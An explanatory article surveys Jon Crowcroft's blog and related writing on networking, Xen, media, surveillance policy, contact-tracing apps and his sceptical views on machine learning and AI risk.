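# Jon Crowcroft's blog: essays and satirical fiction about computing and AI

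## What is the blog, and why does Crowcroft write it?

Jon Crowcroft is a British computer scientist who works on computer networks and distributed systems (programs that run across many machines at once). He has kept a personal blog since at least February 2008. Most posts are short opinion pieces about the internet and technology policy, but he also posts book reviews, travel tips, jokes, mock inventions and some satirical fiction, often only a paragraph long.

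Crowcroft took a physics degree at Cambridge in 1979, then a master's degree (1981) and a doctorate (1993) in computing at University College London (UCL), where he became a professor. He moved to Cambridge in 2001 and is now Marconi Professor of Communications Systems there. In the 1980s he worked on linking networks by satellite, and later on standards for carrying voice and video over the internet. In the 2000s he turned to opportunistic networking, in which phones pass messages to one another when their owners happen to meet. *Jon Crowcroft's Home Page* also lists a position as "researcher-at-large" at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and seats on several technical advisory boards. These include the boards of the Foundation for Information Policy Research, a British think tank on internet policy, and Matrix, a decentralised messaging system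 that runs on many independently controlled machines instead of one operator's.

### Where the writing appears

The blog is one of three places where Crowcroft publishes informally. A second is syslog, a group blog that the Systems Research Group at Cambridge's Computer Laboratory set up to discuss new research. Crowcroft used it largely for conference notes. In April 2016 he reviewed eleven papers from Eurosys, a conference on computer systems, with verdicts as brief as "seems solid" and "neat, but niche". *At LSE workshop on data science mar 27/28* (Crowcroft, 2018) is little more than a link to the programme.

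Some of the syslog posts would have suited the personal blog. In one from November 2013, Crowcroft admitted that, "10 years and 100 papers and algorithms later", nearly every clever scheme for opportunistic networking still delivered a dismal share of its messages. He traced the mistake to the psychologist Stanley Milgram's "six degrees of separation" experiment, which had suggested that a chain of chance contacts could carry a message reliably. Milgram's volunteers had used the post, which is itself an extremely reliable network. In *Opportunistic Networking, Altruism and Disasters+secure p2p socnets*, Crowcroft (2011) combined project news with a recommendation of Rebecca Solnit's book on how people behave in disasters. A few days earlier he had proposed putting a data centre in every electric car, an idea he introduced as "the barking bit".

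The third venue is Crowcroft's Cambridge University web pages, which list formal and comic work together. *Papers and some old projects* lists a Royal Society report on privacy technology close to a science-fiction tale of September 2022 and a complaint about Cambridge's retirement policy. A separate list, *Jon's talks (by academic year)*, links to slides from 2001 to July 2024. Some talks are jokes from the title onwards, such as *A True History of the Internet* (2015), given at St Andrews, which opens with a slide headed "Counter-factual Stuff".

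The blog also includes polemics such as *FIE*, short for "Future Internet Enervation", in which Crowcroft announced that he was "so Bored of the Future Internet" and of the many initiatives to study it. The essay criticizes hype, meaning claims for a technology that go beyond the evidence that it works or is new. Crowcroft submitted it to *Computer Communication Review*, a networking journal, as an editorial note with a warning that nobody had peer reviewed it, a caution that applies to everything on the blog.

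### The name and the strapline

The blog's address on Blogspot, Google's free blogging service, is the word "paravirtualization", the technique behind Xen, a program that a Cambridge team developed in the early 2000s. Crowcroft, Fraser and colleagues explained in *the inevitability of Xen* in August 2005 that Xen divides one physical computer into several isolated virtual ones. Each virtual computer runs its own operating system, called the guest, and its own applications.

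Other products did this by imitating the hardware exactly. VMware, the best known of them, could run a guest such as Windows unaltered. Exact imitation was slow because the x86 processor, the standard chip in personal computers, was not designed for virtual machines. Xen instead offers the guest a slightly different machine that is easier to simulate efficiently. Programmers adapt the guest operating system to match, but applications stay the same. A free-software programmer explained in *paravirt_ops, Xen and VMWare* (2006) that with this approach "the OS knows it's not running directly on the hardware", and so can help the controlling software.

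Besides speed, Crowcroft and colleagues wanted Xen to provide the base for Xenoservers, a larger scheme in which owners of computers anywhere on the internet would let strangers run programs on their machines. Buyers and sellers would trade in a market with almost no central management. Xen's isolation made this conceivable because a guest that crashed or misbehaved would not disrupt the host's other work.

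Below the blog's title, Crowcroft assures readers that all of it is true, on the grounds that "the internet doesn't really exist, so it must be". This fits the blog's address, whether or not he intended it, because a paravirtualized guest also runs on a machine that doesn't really exist, and its programmers have adapted it to do so. Crowcroft makes a similar joke in his profile at the foot of the page, where he laments the local "chronsynclastic infundibuli". The phrase is a near-quotation from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *The Sirens of Titan*, where it refers to places in which contradictory truths all hold. He then refers visitors to Frank Zappa.

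### What a month of posts looks like

The blog's index lists 89 posts for 2008, about one every four days, including ten in February. That month Crowcroft compared fighting over a patent with defending a doctoral thesis, and suggested hiring academic conference committees to judge patents, since academics are cheaper than lawyers and "love talking for free". He reviewed *Founders at Work*, a book of interviews with people who had started technology companies, and noted that the founders often understood only afterwards why their product had succeeded. He also complained about the television series *Primeval* and published a post consisting of a single pun on two terms from network research.

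The post of 24 February on the number of plots in literature gives a fair idea of Crowcroft's method. He begins with the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's claim that human groups nest inside one another, each level slightly more than three times the size of the one before. He then borrows a classification from distributed systems, where designers treat each participant as Byzantine (harmful for no evident gain), altruistic or rational. Many stories have three main characters, so he gives each of them three possible states and concludes that changing one state produces nine plots, "QED". The arithmetic is loose, because if a change has to move a character into a *different* state, each character has only two options and the total is six. This matters little, since Crowcroft ends by calling the model "ultimately futile and reductionist".

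April was quieter, with four posts. In *There are allegedly 70M people on facebook*, Crowcroft (2008) asked how many of those pages belonged to the dead and left readers to "do the math". On the same day he posted a practical comparison of public-transport planners in London, Paris and Madrid. London's had recommended the Heathrow Express for his trip from King's Cross to Heathrow, although the Piccadilly line took the same time with no changes and cost £26 less for a return. The week before, a Madrid taxi driver's satnav had made him worry that the job was losing its skill, and then that a clever driver could hack the map to cheat a passenger.

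The fourth post, dated 1 April and full of typing errors and mock program code, is about uploading a human mind. It is the first to discuss Xen, the software named in the blog's address. Xen can move a running operating system from one physical machine to another, and the Cambridge team had moved a live server for the game *Quake* with an interruption of less than a tenth of a second. Crowcroft applies the procedure to a person. He treats consciousness as one thread of a program watching the other threads, so a mind could be moved by pausing them all, saving their state and restarting them on new hardware. But this makes a copy, so the old person would still be there unless somebody terminated the original, and if the copy then turned out to be faulty, it would be too late. Crowcroft also asks whether the restart counts as resuscitation or rebirth, and whether the new person's memories are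 memories at all or only "restored backups". These are serious questions in the philosophy of personal identity, and he leaves them open.

None of this reads as if anyone had edited it. Misspellings survive even in titles, and several posts stop when the thought does.

By 2011 Crowcroft was posting less often on his personal blog, with four posts from June to November. He also put at least six posts on syslog between 18 March and 22 May that year. He was still using the personal blog on 15 February 2019, when he posted *the center for mathematical seances*, which describes an imaginary Cambridge institute that saves on salaries because many of its staff are dead. The blog therefore spans at least eleven years. His home page, which he last revised on 28 March 2026, links to it, but the link doesn't show how often new posts appear.

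### The case against "legacy media"

Crowcroft came closest to explaining why he writes in this form in two posts, three and a half years apart. The first, from 17 February 2008, reviews *Flat Earth News*, in which the journalist Nick Davies accused the British press of recycling public relations material as news. Crowcroft liked the book, especially its account of how the public came to be so misinformed before the Iraq war, but he found it repetitive and was surprised that Davies had not cited Jerry Mander's much older *Four Arguments for the Elimination of Television*.

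Crowcroft wrote that people who work in traditional media "vastly underrate" the accuracy and timeliness of wikis and blogs, and the evidence they give of their sources. He had recently asked the UK research councils to fund him as a "media fellow", who would explain computer science to the public through MySpace, Facebook, a wiki and podcasts. The reviewers thought this sounded fun, but told him to find a production company and do it "properly", on radio and television. This amazed Crowcroft, because the young people he hoped to reach watched and heard almost no documentaries there. His choice of channels, at least, now looks sound, because podcasts and online video have become ordinary ways to explain science.

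The larger claim treats several qualities as one, though a source can have some without the others. Crowcroft has good grounds for what he says about provenance, because a wiki keeps its earlier versions and a blogger can link to the document under discussion, whereas a newspaper that reprints a press release may never mention it. But a statement can be false even when readers know exactly where it came from. Crowcroft gives no figures on accuracy, though his post faults the press for attacking the internet "without decent evidence". His explanation for the attacks, that traditional media feared being found out, is a guess. He also makes his claim conditional, saying that the average person can learn what is going on "with the right search tools and a little discernment".

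The claim has some support as a description of 2008. In *The lost Internet* (2025), the technology journalist Wendy Grossman writes that the web shifted in the late 2000s from "largely unreliable opinions" to being full of factual sites that people could trust. Wikipedia had matured by then, OpenStreetMap had joined it, and Google's results were useful. This is one writer's recollection, not a measurement, and Grossman is not a neutral source, since she gave a talk with Crowcroft in 2023. She also regards that period as over.

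Crowcroft soon ran into exceptions. In April 2011 he tried to set up computers, phones and hearing aids for his mother, who was losing her sight and hearing. He wrote on syslog that free repair manuals and good advice were easy to find for most gadgets, and that he had used them to fix a laptop's DVD drive. For hearing aids he found "ripoff merchants" and generic advice, but no site that explained what the buttons did. A month later he warned social network researchers about Twitter spambots that did not identify themselves as bots. It seems that online information was good where many capable people cared about the subject and had nothing to sell.

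By 2019 Crowcroft was giving talks with "misinformation" in the title. In September 2023 he and Grossman presented *Small data* at Gikii, a workshop on law, technology and popular culture. One slide, headed "Signal to noise can only get worse", begins with large language models, which are machine-learning systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Machine learning is the practice of building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. The second item is Flu Trends, Google's attempt to track influenza from people's searches, which later badly overestimated how common the disease was. (In June 2011 Crowcroft had suggested on the blog that the location of Google searches might help to trace an outbreak of E. coli in Germany.) The last is model collapse, the decline in quality when developers train new models on the output of older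 ones.

All this weakens the condition in the 2008 post more than the claim itself. Wikis still show their edits and bloggers still link to their sources, but finding such pages takes more than the little discernment Crowcroft asked for when a search also returns fluent text with no traceable author. Some people still make the original argument almost unchanged. In *the internet is real life*, the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in internet companies, praises online platforms for letting readers see the details without the "selective editing and spin" of traditional outlets. It concedes that one might have expected "unreliable AI slop" to send audiences back to newspapers, but answers that they do not seem to be going back, which doesn't show whether what they read online is true.

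### The blog as a diary

In the second post, of 1 October 2011, Crowcroft describes blogging as a form of memory. Facebook had just announced at its developers' conference that it was moving from "status" to "timeline", and he expected people to blog even less as a result. He wrote that a blog is a web log, like an old-fashioned diary, and praised it for "making our memories both more persistent and more personal". He thought Facebook would replace it with trivia that buried anything older than three minutes. He called this "global amnesia" and compared it to 500 million people living like the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories. In his view, the web had already done something similar when it wiped out whatever dated from before 1992, until archivists scanned the older material and put it online.

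The post's prediction about Facebook's Timeline was wrong. Timeline turned out to be a profile page that arranged a user's old posts by year, which made them easier to find. Crowcroft's fear fits the constantly refreshed news feed better.

He had objected to Facebook more strongly that spring. *St Patrick's Day* (Crowcroft, 2011), a syslog post prompted by Lewis Hyde's book about gifts, describes what people tell one another online as a gift and accuses Mark Zuckerberg of cheapening it by turning it into a commodity. On this view the problem is who controls the diary, which a new page layout would not fix. Crowcroft's own field offered a remedy. In May he reported on syslog that the Social Nets project had built a prototype called Safebook, a social network with no central operator. The blog itself is less independent, since Google hosts it. Crowcroft also posted little that autumn. The entry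 before his lament for blogging dates from 2 August, and the one after it from 12 November.

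## What do the posts argue about surveillance, privacy and technology policy?

In his policy posts, Crowcroft repeatedly discusses who controls the machines and data that other people depend on. He prefers many owners to one, but he is more relaxed about the collection of personal data than this preference might suggest. Most of the posts date from 2011, and a later group deals with the Covid-19 apps of 2020. His interest in the subject is older, since *Some of Jon's Past Papers* lists a talk from September 2000 called "Surveillance by Design".

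### The cyberwar post

Crowcroft's post of 12 November 2011 followed a Cambridge meeting on cyberwarfare. Speakers had disagreed about whether cyberwarfare was a new dimension of war, alongside land, sea and air, or an extra aspect of the existing ones. Crowcroft called this debate "naval gazing". He wanted to know what a real attack would consist of and whether the victim would recognise it.

In a provocative example, Crowcroft writes that World War III has begun and that it is a cyberwar, recognizable because you can't identify the attacker and probably won't get the chance to hit back. He first blames unknown people at the International Monetary Fund and in global finance for bringing down the government of Iceland and pushing Portugal, Italy and Greece into unity governments and austerity that their voters did not want. A few lines later he wonders whether China did it by manipulating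 markets.

The post appeared on the day Silvio Berlusconi resigned in Italy and the day after a former central banker became prime minister of Greece, which explains some of its mood. But Crowcroft offers no evidence of an attack. Iceland's banks had collapsed under their own debts, Greece could no longer afford to borrow, and Portugal had changed its government at an ordinary election in June. His reasoning also cannot be disproved, because if an invisible enemy is the mark of a cyberwar, finding no enemy counts as proof. The idea works better as an illustration, since a government watching its bond market collapse might well struggle to tell panic from sabotage.

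The rest of the post is serious. Crowcroft asks readers what they would do if phones, radio, television and the internet all failed tomorrow, and whether they have ever tested restarting everything from cold. He points out that engineers were connecting energy, heating and transport systems to the internet and to one another. Researchers had good models of each network separately, but he doubts that anyone understood how the networks would behave once joined. He then makes three proposals.

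The first is a law that would make victims report attacks, just as doctors must report certain infections to public health authorities. Legislators have largely adopted this idea since the post appeared in 2011. A 2016 EU directive obliged operators of essential services to report serious incidents, and British regulations of 2018 gave them 72 hours to do it. The EU's replacement directive of 2022 covers more industries and requires a first warning within 24 hours. British ministers proposed the same limit in a bill they introduced in November 2025. The analogy with disease has a weakness, because doctors report other people's illnesses, while companies have to report incidents that may embarrass them. The 2018 rules also applied only when an incident significantly disrupted the service, so an intruder who only looked around might never be reported.

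Crowcroft's second proposal is a treaty to restrict sales of weapons, such as tools for monitoring whole populations, while allowing sales of defences, such as firewalls, intrusion detection and Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. Governments partly did this in December 2013, when members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on arms exports, added internet surveillance systems and software for breaking into devices to their control lists. Security researchers protested that the wording could stop them sharing details of flaws across borders in order to fix them, and the members added exemptions in 2017. Weapons and defences were evidently harder to separate than Crowcroft's list implies. Even firewalls work by filtering traffic, and a month before his post activists had revealed that Syria was censoring the web with filtering equipment made by an American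 company, Blue Coat.

Crowcroft's third proposal was that the UK should immediately settle with its allies, through NATO or the "special relationship", how it would get software updates if the United States came under attack. In that case, the US could cut its external links at the exchange points where networks meet. Updates for Windows, Linux, Apple devices and Cisco's network equipment all came through delivery networks rooted in the US, so Britain would stop receiving fixes just when it most needed them.

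No government has announced such a treaty, but the dependence he described has become a common worry in Europe. He had imagined an ally cutting others off as a side effect of defending itself, whereas the debate of 2025 and 2026 is about an ally that might do so on purpose. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the US imposed sanctions on him, although Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. The court later chose to move to a German open-source office package, and in January 2026 the French government said its departments would replace American video-call services with a French one by 2027. A treaty would offer little protection against an ally that had decided to break it, which may be why governments are considering replacing the software instead.

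### Three out of ten for the Future Internet

On 2 August 2011, three months before the cyberwar post, Crowcroft reviewed a report on the "Future Internet" from a network run by the Technology Strategy Board, a UK government body that funded innovation. He gave it three marks out of ten "for effort". He complained that the report had no coherent list of challenges that Britain was particularly equipped to meet, and that it mixed technical details, such as the move to a new format for internet addresses, with vague phrases about an "Internet of People and Things". His largest complaint was that it did not try to make the future "real" or "personal".

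Crowcroft used "real" to mean starting from what Britain was good at. His list included games, software for cloud and mobile services, and medical instruments, much of it made by very small companies. The list did not include telecoms, and he asked readers never to mention BT or Vodafone in this connection. He wanted a table with sectors such as transport, energy and health as rows and the ways a network could help them as columns. For example, video calls could replace some journeys, and the electricity grid could copy the internet by letting homes that generate power supply one another. It is reasonable to ask for such a table in a strategy paper, but his own has placeholder letters such as x, y and z instead of entries.

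"Personal" covered accessibility, the digital divide and privacy. Here Crowcroft cites Tony Blair's plan for a central National Health Service (NHS) database of everyone's records from cradle to grave, which he says was doomed from the first day because such problems are not purely technological. He would prefer something decentralised and "human centered", but he doesn't describe how it would work.

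He was right that the plan was in trouble. The following month, the government announced that it would dismantle the National Programme for IT, which the plan was part of. According to HSJ, a trade publication for health service managers, the prevailing view afterwards was that local organisations should make their own arrangements, and this left "a tangled mess of bespoke IT systems of variable quality". HSJ also reported that a working group for the government's 10-Year Health Plan wanted technology and data to become "a more centralised service". Whether to centralise patient records is still an open question. Public Policy Projects' *Designing the future health and care digital architecture* (2025), which records a round table of people in the field, has a section on centralised versus distributed records.

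This counts more against leaving each hospital to buy what it likes than against the internet's kind of decentralisation, in which thousands of owners run their own networks but all follow the same protocols. Crowcroft's argument would have been stronger if he had made that distinction in 2011.

### Checking up on the cloud

A customer can ask a cloud company to delete a record but has no easy way of knowing whether it did. In *proof of deletion*, a syslog post of 25 October, Crowcroft (2011) suggested using a trusted third party, which he nicknamed "the grim reaper". The customer encrypts the data in a form that still permits certain searches. To delete a record, the customer gives the record's key to the third party, which passes the instruction to the company and later searches for the record through an anonymous service such as Tor. If the company has deleted the record, the search should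 return "not found".

Because the inspector is anonymous, the company can't tell the inspector from any other user, so it can't hide the record from one while serving it to the rest. The inspector can also return at any time, long after the customer has lost interest. But none of this proves deletion, because a company could answer "not found" to everybody and keep a copy offline. Crowcroft concedes this, and says only that the company could not keep the data "in any useful way". That is true of data whose value lies in serving it to outsiders. If a company wanted the copy for itself, only the encryption might stop it.

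A month earlier Crowcroft had heard a talk from IBM that applied a similar idea to finance. Banks would share data about their risks through a third party, which he compared to checking compliance with a nuclear test ban. The Vickers report of 2011 instead proposed separating high-street banking from riskier business. Crowcroft likened this to quarantine and thought it would be much easier to carry out than a sudden move to transparency. Britain adopted the separation, which took effect in 2019.

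Safebook is a social network without a central operator, so there is no company to check up on. Users' friends keep copies of their profiles, and requests pass along chains of acquaintances so that outsiders can't easily see who is asking. The design relies on people giving storage and computer time to one another. Crowcroft thought this realistic because he believed people are altruistic more often than not, at least when there isn't too much money involved. Safebook never became a rival to Facebook, and its design can't work for people whose friends are all on another network.

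In January 2012, Crowcroft (2012) complained on syslog that nobody at a discussion of social networks had asked whether such networks might make new forms of government possible. He half-jokingly suggested "cyber-syndical anarchism", as a question in brackets. He also made the sound methodological point that researchers were studying the Arab Spring but ignoring countries such as Spain and Greece, where he thought online protest had been much stronger and had changed nothing.

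### Privacy in an outbreak

On 4 June 2011, three days after announcing Safebook's release on syslog, Crowcroft proposed using the locations of Google searches and the online grocery orders of affected households to help trace the source of an E. coli outbreak in Germany. The outbreak had made about 2,000 people ill, and investigators had wrongly suspected Spanish cucumbers. Symptoms took about eight days to appear, so patients had to remember many meals. Crowcroft added that privacy "is not an issue in a notifiable disease outbreak", at least in most countries.

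German authorities identified the source, contaminated sprouts, six days later. They did it without search data, partly by using bills and photographs to work out what groups of diners had eaten at the same restaurant. This method is fairly close to Crowcroft's idea about shopping records.

Crowcroft's remark about privacy is too broad. The law on notifiable diseases lets doctors pass on patients' details, but it doesn't follow that a search company may hand over the queries of everybody in Hamburg. He groups these queries with the grocery orders of 2,000 known patients without comment, though sharing the orders is a much smaller intrusion and many of those patients would presumably have agreed to it.

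This can be consistent with Safebook and the attack on the NHS database if he objects to one organisation holding everyone's data permanently and for any purpose, but not to investigators briefly using some of it to stop an epidemic. The 2011 posts never state that principle. He came closer to stating it nine years later, when the same conflict arose on a far larger scale.

### Contact-tracing apps

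In 2011, Crowcroft and Eiko Yoneki had shown with a project called FluPhone that phones could record who had been near whom, as Grossman (2020) recounts in *Appified*. Most of the Covid-19 apps used Bluetooth, the short-range radio in phones, to exchange random codes with other phones nearby. In a centralised design, the phone of someone who tests positive uploads the codes it has received, and a government server works out whom to warn. In a decentralised design, the server publishes only the codes that the patient's own phone sent out, and every other phone checks whether it has received any of them. Apple and Google jointly offered a decentralised system and refused to support centralised ones. Grossman attributes the refusal largely to the danger of central records in many of the countries where the companies sell phones.

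In *ethics, policy, regulation and contact tracing apps* (20 April 2020), Crowcroft defended the apps against their critics and praised Apple and Google's design as "a more ethical way forward". His main argument was that the apps should be compared with manual contact tracing. Human tracers also collect private information, from patients who are probably under stress and who forget some encounters and misremember others. Medicine accepts a new method if it is at least as good as the existing one, so critics should first find out how good manual tracing is. He acknowledged the danger of "mission creep", the gradual use of data for other purposes, and wanted technical and legal limits on it, including an end date. He was impatient with ethicists who had not read the standard protocols for clinical trials.

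The comparison is more useful for judging accuracy than surveillance. A team of tracers can question only a limited number of people, and the health service can disband it, whereas an app puts a recording system in millions of pockets. Parliament's Human Rights Committee accordingly held the app to a stricter standard. Grossman reports that the committee found the level of data collection unjustifiable without clear benefits, and asked for new legislation and a review every 21 days. Eight days before Crowcroft's post, Ross Anderson, a Cambridge colleague whom the NHS was consulting, questioned in *Contact Tracing in the Real World* (2020) how well the apps, and decentralised systems generally, would work in practice.

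Crowcroft told critics of Bluetooth's accuracy to produce measurements. Douglas Leith and Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin took some on a tram later that year. With the Swiss and German settings, phones using the Apple and Google system detected none of the close contacts, and with the Italian settings they did no better than picking passengers at random. Detection is hard on a tram because its metal walls reflect radio signals, but people also catch infections from strangers there.

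Coverage was another difficulty. Crowcroft estimated that 75–80% of people had a smartphone and that 60–75% of phones might be suitable, so 45–60% of people could take part. An app records a meeting only if both people use it, so if people mix at random, the share of meetings it can record is the square of the share of people using it. Even if everyone with a suitable phone joined, that would be about 20–36%. Crowcroft wrote that a few per cent of the population would be enough for the original purpose of helping epidemiologists measure how the disease spread. That is plausible, but if 5% of people used the app, it would record one meeting in 400, far too few to warn many people.

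The British app did better than this arithmetic might suggest. Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that about 28% of people in England and Wales used it regularly, and that it prevented roughly 284,000 or 594,000 cases by the end of 2020, depending on the method. Some of them had advised on the app and so had a stake in the findings, but the result supports Crowcroft's view that an imperfect tool could be worth having alongside manual tracing.

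By then the NHS had switched the app from a centralised design to a decentralised one. *UK Contact Tracing App Switches Approach* (2020), a 1 July note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the change followed trials in which both designs showed advantages and disadvantages. LSE's *The NHS contact tracing app fell foul of privacy concerns* (2021) attributes the change to Apple and Google's terms and raises the question of whether the original design was the right one.

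Crowcroft had some sympathy with that view. His slides for a talk from around this time, *C-19 Tracker/Tracer Apps*, list what the NHS could do with data that a decentralised app leaves on the phone: adjust the Bluetooth settings, estimate risk better and detect events at which one person had infected many. The options on the slides include secure computation, which analyses data without revealing it to any single party, and trusting the NHS "not to be bozos". The slides also list travel-card and number-plate data as possible sources, and "lockdown compliance" as a possible use, which is the sort of mission creep he had warned about in April. Crowcroft responds to the fear that all this might become surveillance technology with "that's why we have GDPR & IPA". GDPR is European data protection law. The IPA, or Investigatory Powers Act, is an odd reassurance, because it allows British intelligence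 agencies to collect data in bulk, though with judges' approval.

In the same slides, Crowcroft considers certificates that would let people prove a test result to, say, an employer. He compares this to proving that one is over 18, and says the certificates would need a picture or biometric check and an assurance that nobody would use the data for anything else. Such assurances are hard to keep. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age.

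Apple and Google's system kept the record of people's contacts out of government hands, but it let two companies decide what kind of app a health service could run. *Redhouse Gases* (Crowcroft, Tyson and Mortier, December 2020), a manifesto for "re-decentralization", uses centralisation to refer to "ownership and management". By that definition the tracing system was highly centralised, even though its data storage was decentralised. Crowcroft's April post had praised the decentralised storage but did not discuss the companies' control, although he had complained about the same kind of dependence in 2011, when writing about software updates.

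## What does Crowcroft say about machine learning and AI?

Crowcroft regards machine learning as useful statistics and most talk about AI as hype. He argued this on his blog in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, in a series of posts that began in May with notes on American regulation and ended in December with *Just what is autonomy* (2023). Talk slides, a syslog post and a science-fiction essay on his Cambridge pages cover earlier and later years. Much of his scepticism is about large language models, which have changed more since 2023 than anything else he discusses.

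### Pattern matchers

In a blog post of 21 August 2023 about using AI to run networks, Crowcroft repeats a description of language models as "a slightly better predictive text engine". He lists methods that he thinks suit networks better. Radio receivers have long used statistics to work out which signal was most probably sent. Small neural networks can learn from past traffic how to spread new traffic across links, and causal inference, which tries to separate causes from correlations, can trace faults in a mobile phone network. He sees a use for language models only where people configure equipment by typing commands, and even there he thinks a small specialised model would do.

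In talk slides from that summer titled *But what did AI ever do for us?*, Crowcroft (2023) gave ten examples of AI's usefulness, which include designing processors, balancing energy grids and modelling epidemics, but not chatbots.

Crowcroft's main objection to language models was that nobody could explain their outputs. Engineers have tools that estimate how much each input contributed to a result, but he wrote that most of these would not work on models that large. This is a fair worry in a network, where somebody is liable for an outage. He is less reliable on how the models work. He describes them as matching a prompt against a database of training data, but a trained model has no such database. It contains numbers adjusted during training, and although it can memorise passages, it can also combine what it has learned in new ways.

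In *scholastic parrots* (20 November 2023), Crowcroft denies that language models think. He starts from the science-fiction writer Theodore Sturgeon, who answered the complaint that most science fiction is terrible by saying that most of everything is. Crowcroft argues that people act mostly out of habit, so a model trained on whatever they publish gives an accurate picture of mediocrity. It could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, if the person and the questions were average. He expects it to fail if Alan Turing were the person and Shakespeare and Marie Curie asked the questions, because people occasionally "engage our brains, which it cannot do".

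That view was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, but it is now wrong. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models had no published solutions to copy. Crowcroft overlooked that after training a model to imitate text, developers train it further by rewarding correct answers, which can take it well beyond the average of that text.

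In *Scaling Science like Systems*, Crowcroft (2025) complained that AI researchers were publishing more than 10,000 papers a year, of which nobody could read more than 1%. He wrote that science means what humans know, and asked how to keep human scientists "in-the-loop". Progress in mathematics bears on this worry. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three Olympiad problems and wrote its proofs in code that a computer could check, so mathematicians can be sure that such a proof is correct before they understand it.

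### People and instruments

Two of the 2023 posts are about how people and automated systems should share work. In *Loopy AI versus the Human* (30 May), Crowcroft describes passport desks that require visitors to present their face and each hand in a fixed order. A conference speaker proposed an AI that would tell visitors what they were doing wrong. Crowcroft found the idea that humans should fit in with the machine "abhorrent". Software can easily tell a left hand from a right one, so he would let visitors present their hands in any order.

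*Just what is autonomy* is about a "proxybot" that carries out somebody's instructions far away and has to improvise when something unforeseen happens. Crowcroft argues that the bot is still an instrument, and that distance in space or time doesn't reduce the programmer's responsibility. The programmer and the bot might "agree" to hand over agency, but he asks how anyone would know they had. The argument works well for a program made of explicit rules, but it is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody writes down what the model will do in each situation. One company may also train the model, another deploy it and a customer give it the instruction, so although people may still be responsible, it is no longer obvious which of them is "the programmer".

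### Warnings and regulation

Crowcroft was as sceptical of warnings about AI as he was of the sales talk, partly because the same companies were producing both. In his notes of 18 May 2023, he asks why American technology firms were calling for regulation. He suggests they did so because European law was coming anyway, they had legal trouble over their training data, and free models were undercutting them. He adds that self-regulation had worked badly for social media, but official regulators can also fall under an industry's influence. He calls this "not a simple story" because he thinks the internet has been governed fairly well.

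He also writes, mistakenly, that the free models, such as Meta's LLaMA, avoided copyright and privacy problems. By September, he and Grossman had quoted a report in their slides that three authors were suing Meta for using their books to train LLaMA.

In a post of 19 June, Crowcroft plays down the danger of AI-written misinformation. He says that propagandists managed without AI for over a century, and that people already receive more messages than they have time to read. This is a good reason to doubt that volume alone will change many minds. He also says that culture fixes the share of people who are easily swayed, but he offers no evidence for this. But extra misinformation can do harm without persuading anybody, if it makes reliable pages harder to find.

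*Existential threads* (10 July) ranks four threats. Language models threaten journalists who don't do their job properly, nuclear fusion threatens the fossil fuel industry, and quantum computers threaten some old codes that already have replacements. Climate catastrophe, which the post dates to "yesterday", threatens everything. Artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) "might happen" if we survive the rest.

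In *dangerous AI piffle* (21 September), Crowcroft argues that "dangerous AI is a red herring" and that the real danger is distraction. He points out that E=mc² was dangerous too, since people learned from it about atom bombs as well as nuclear power. The bad outcomes he lists are familiar engineering failures: an unexplainable model that gave false confidence in a scheme to cool the planet, models that revealed personal data, and insecure systems that let hackers break the power or water supply.

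The list doesn't support the conclusion. A blackout is just as harmful even if engineers already know that they should write secure software, and Crowcroft doesn't consider whether AI might also create dangers that have no familiar remedy. *Big bang, low bar* (2023), an essay on judging risks, argues that the greater the potential damage, the less evidence we should need before taking a risk seriously. By that principle, Crowcroft can't dismiss a catastrophe just by showing that it is speculative. He doesn't estimate how likely one is anywhere in his writing on AI. A month after the "piffle" post, he sat on the panel at the Royal Society's *Science x AI Safety* (2023), a public discussion held a week before the British government's summit on AI safety.

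In *We need the Asilomar Conference for AI*, an undated slide that cites two papers from early 2026, Crowcroft calls, at least half in jest, for a conference on AI's dangers. He compares AI to recombinant DNA and declares that "this stuff is too dangerous to let loose". His proposed remedy is the Butlerian Jihad, the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, "or perhaps" research on human-centred AI. The Jihad also inspires a campaign in Crowcroft's story *Finite Loop Mews*.

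In the 2023 post, Crowcroft described Asilomar, a 1975 meeting of biologists in California, as an agreement not to work on recombinant DNA. But the biologists had already paused some experiments, and at Asilomar they agreed on safety rules that allowed most of the work to resume. Those rules are a more useful precedent for AI than a ban would be.

The slide's two papers are about lost skills and crime, so the slide doesn't show that Crowcroft now fears human extinction. "Dumbing Down Doctors" links to Shen and Tamkin's *How AI impacts skill formation* (2026), which studied programmers, not doctors. It found that those who learned an unfamiliar tool with AI help understood it less well afterwards. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), a paper on training new programmers, also cites this study. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar result with logic puzzles.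 Participants could ask for AI help only in the middle of three phases, and those who asked did worse in the last phase, although they had chosen for themselves whether to ask. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that nobody has yet shown this effect in the general population, because the experiments are small and the data on everyday use don't measure learning.

According to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), AI coding tools have mostly helped criminals who could already program, while beginners get more from ready-made scripts. The label "Bad Vibes in the Dark Web" makes the paper sound more alarming than it is. The larger risk the paper describes is that layoffs and a poor job market may push honest programmers into crime.

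### Three tests for a new technology

In *How to tell when a tech is not ready*, a talk given at Cumberland Lodge on 17 September 2019, Crowcroft (2019) set out a general method for spotting hype. *Jon's talks* lists it as "Are You Ready, Tech Eddy?" He advised his audience to look for confusing new names for old things, things that are older than they seem, and new things that are slower than the old ones. He applied these tests to distributed ledgers, machine learning and the internet of things, with government as the likely customer.

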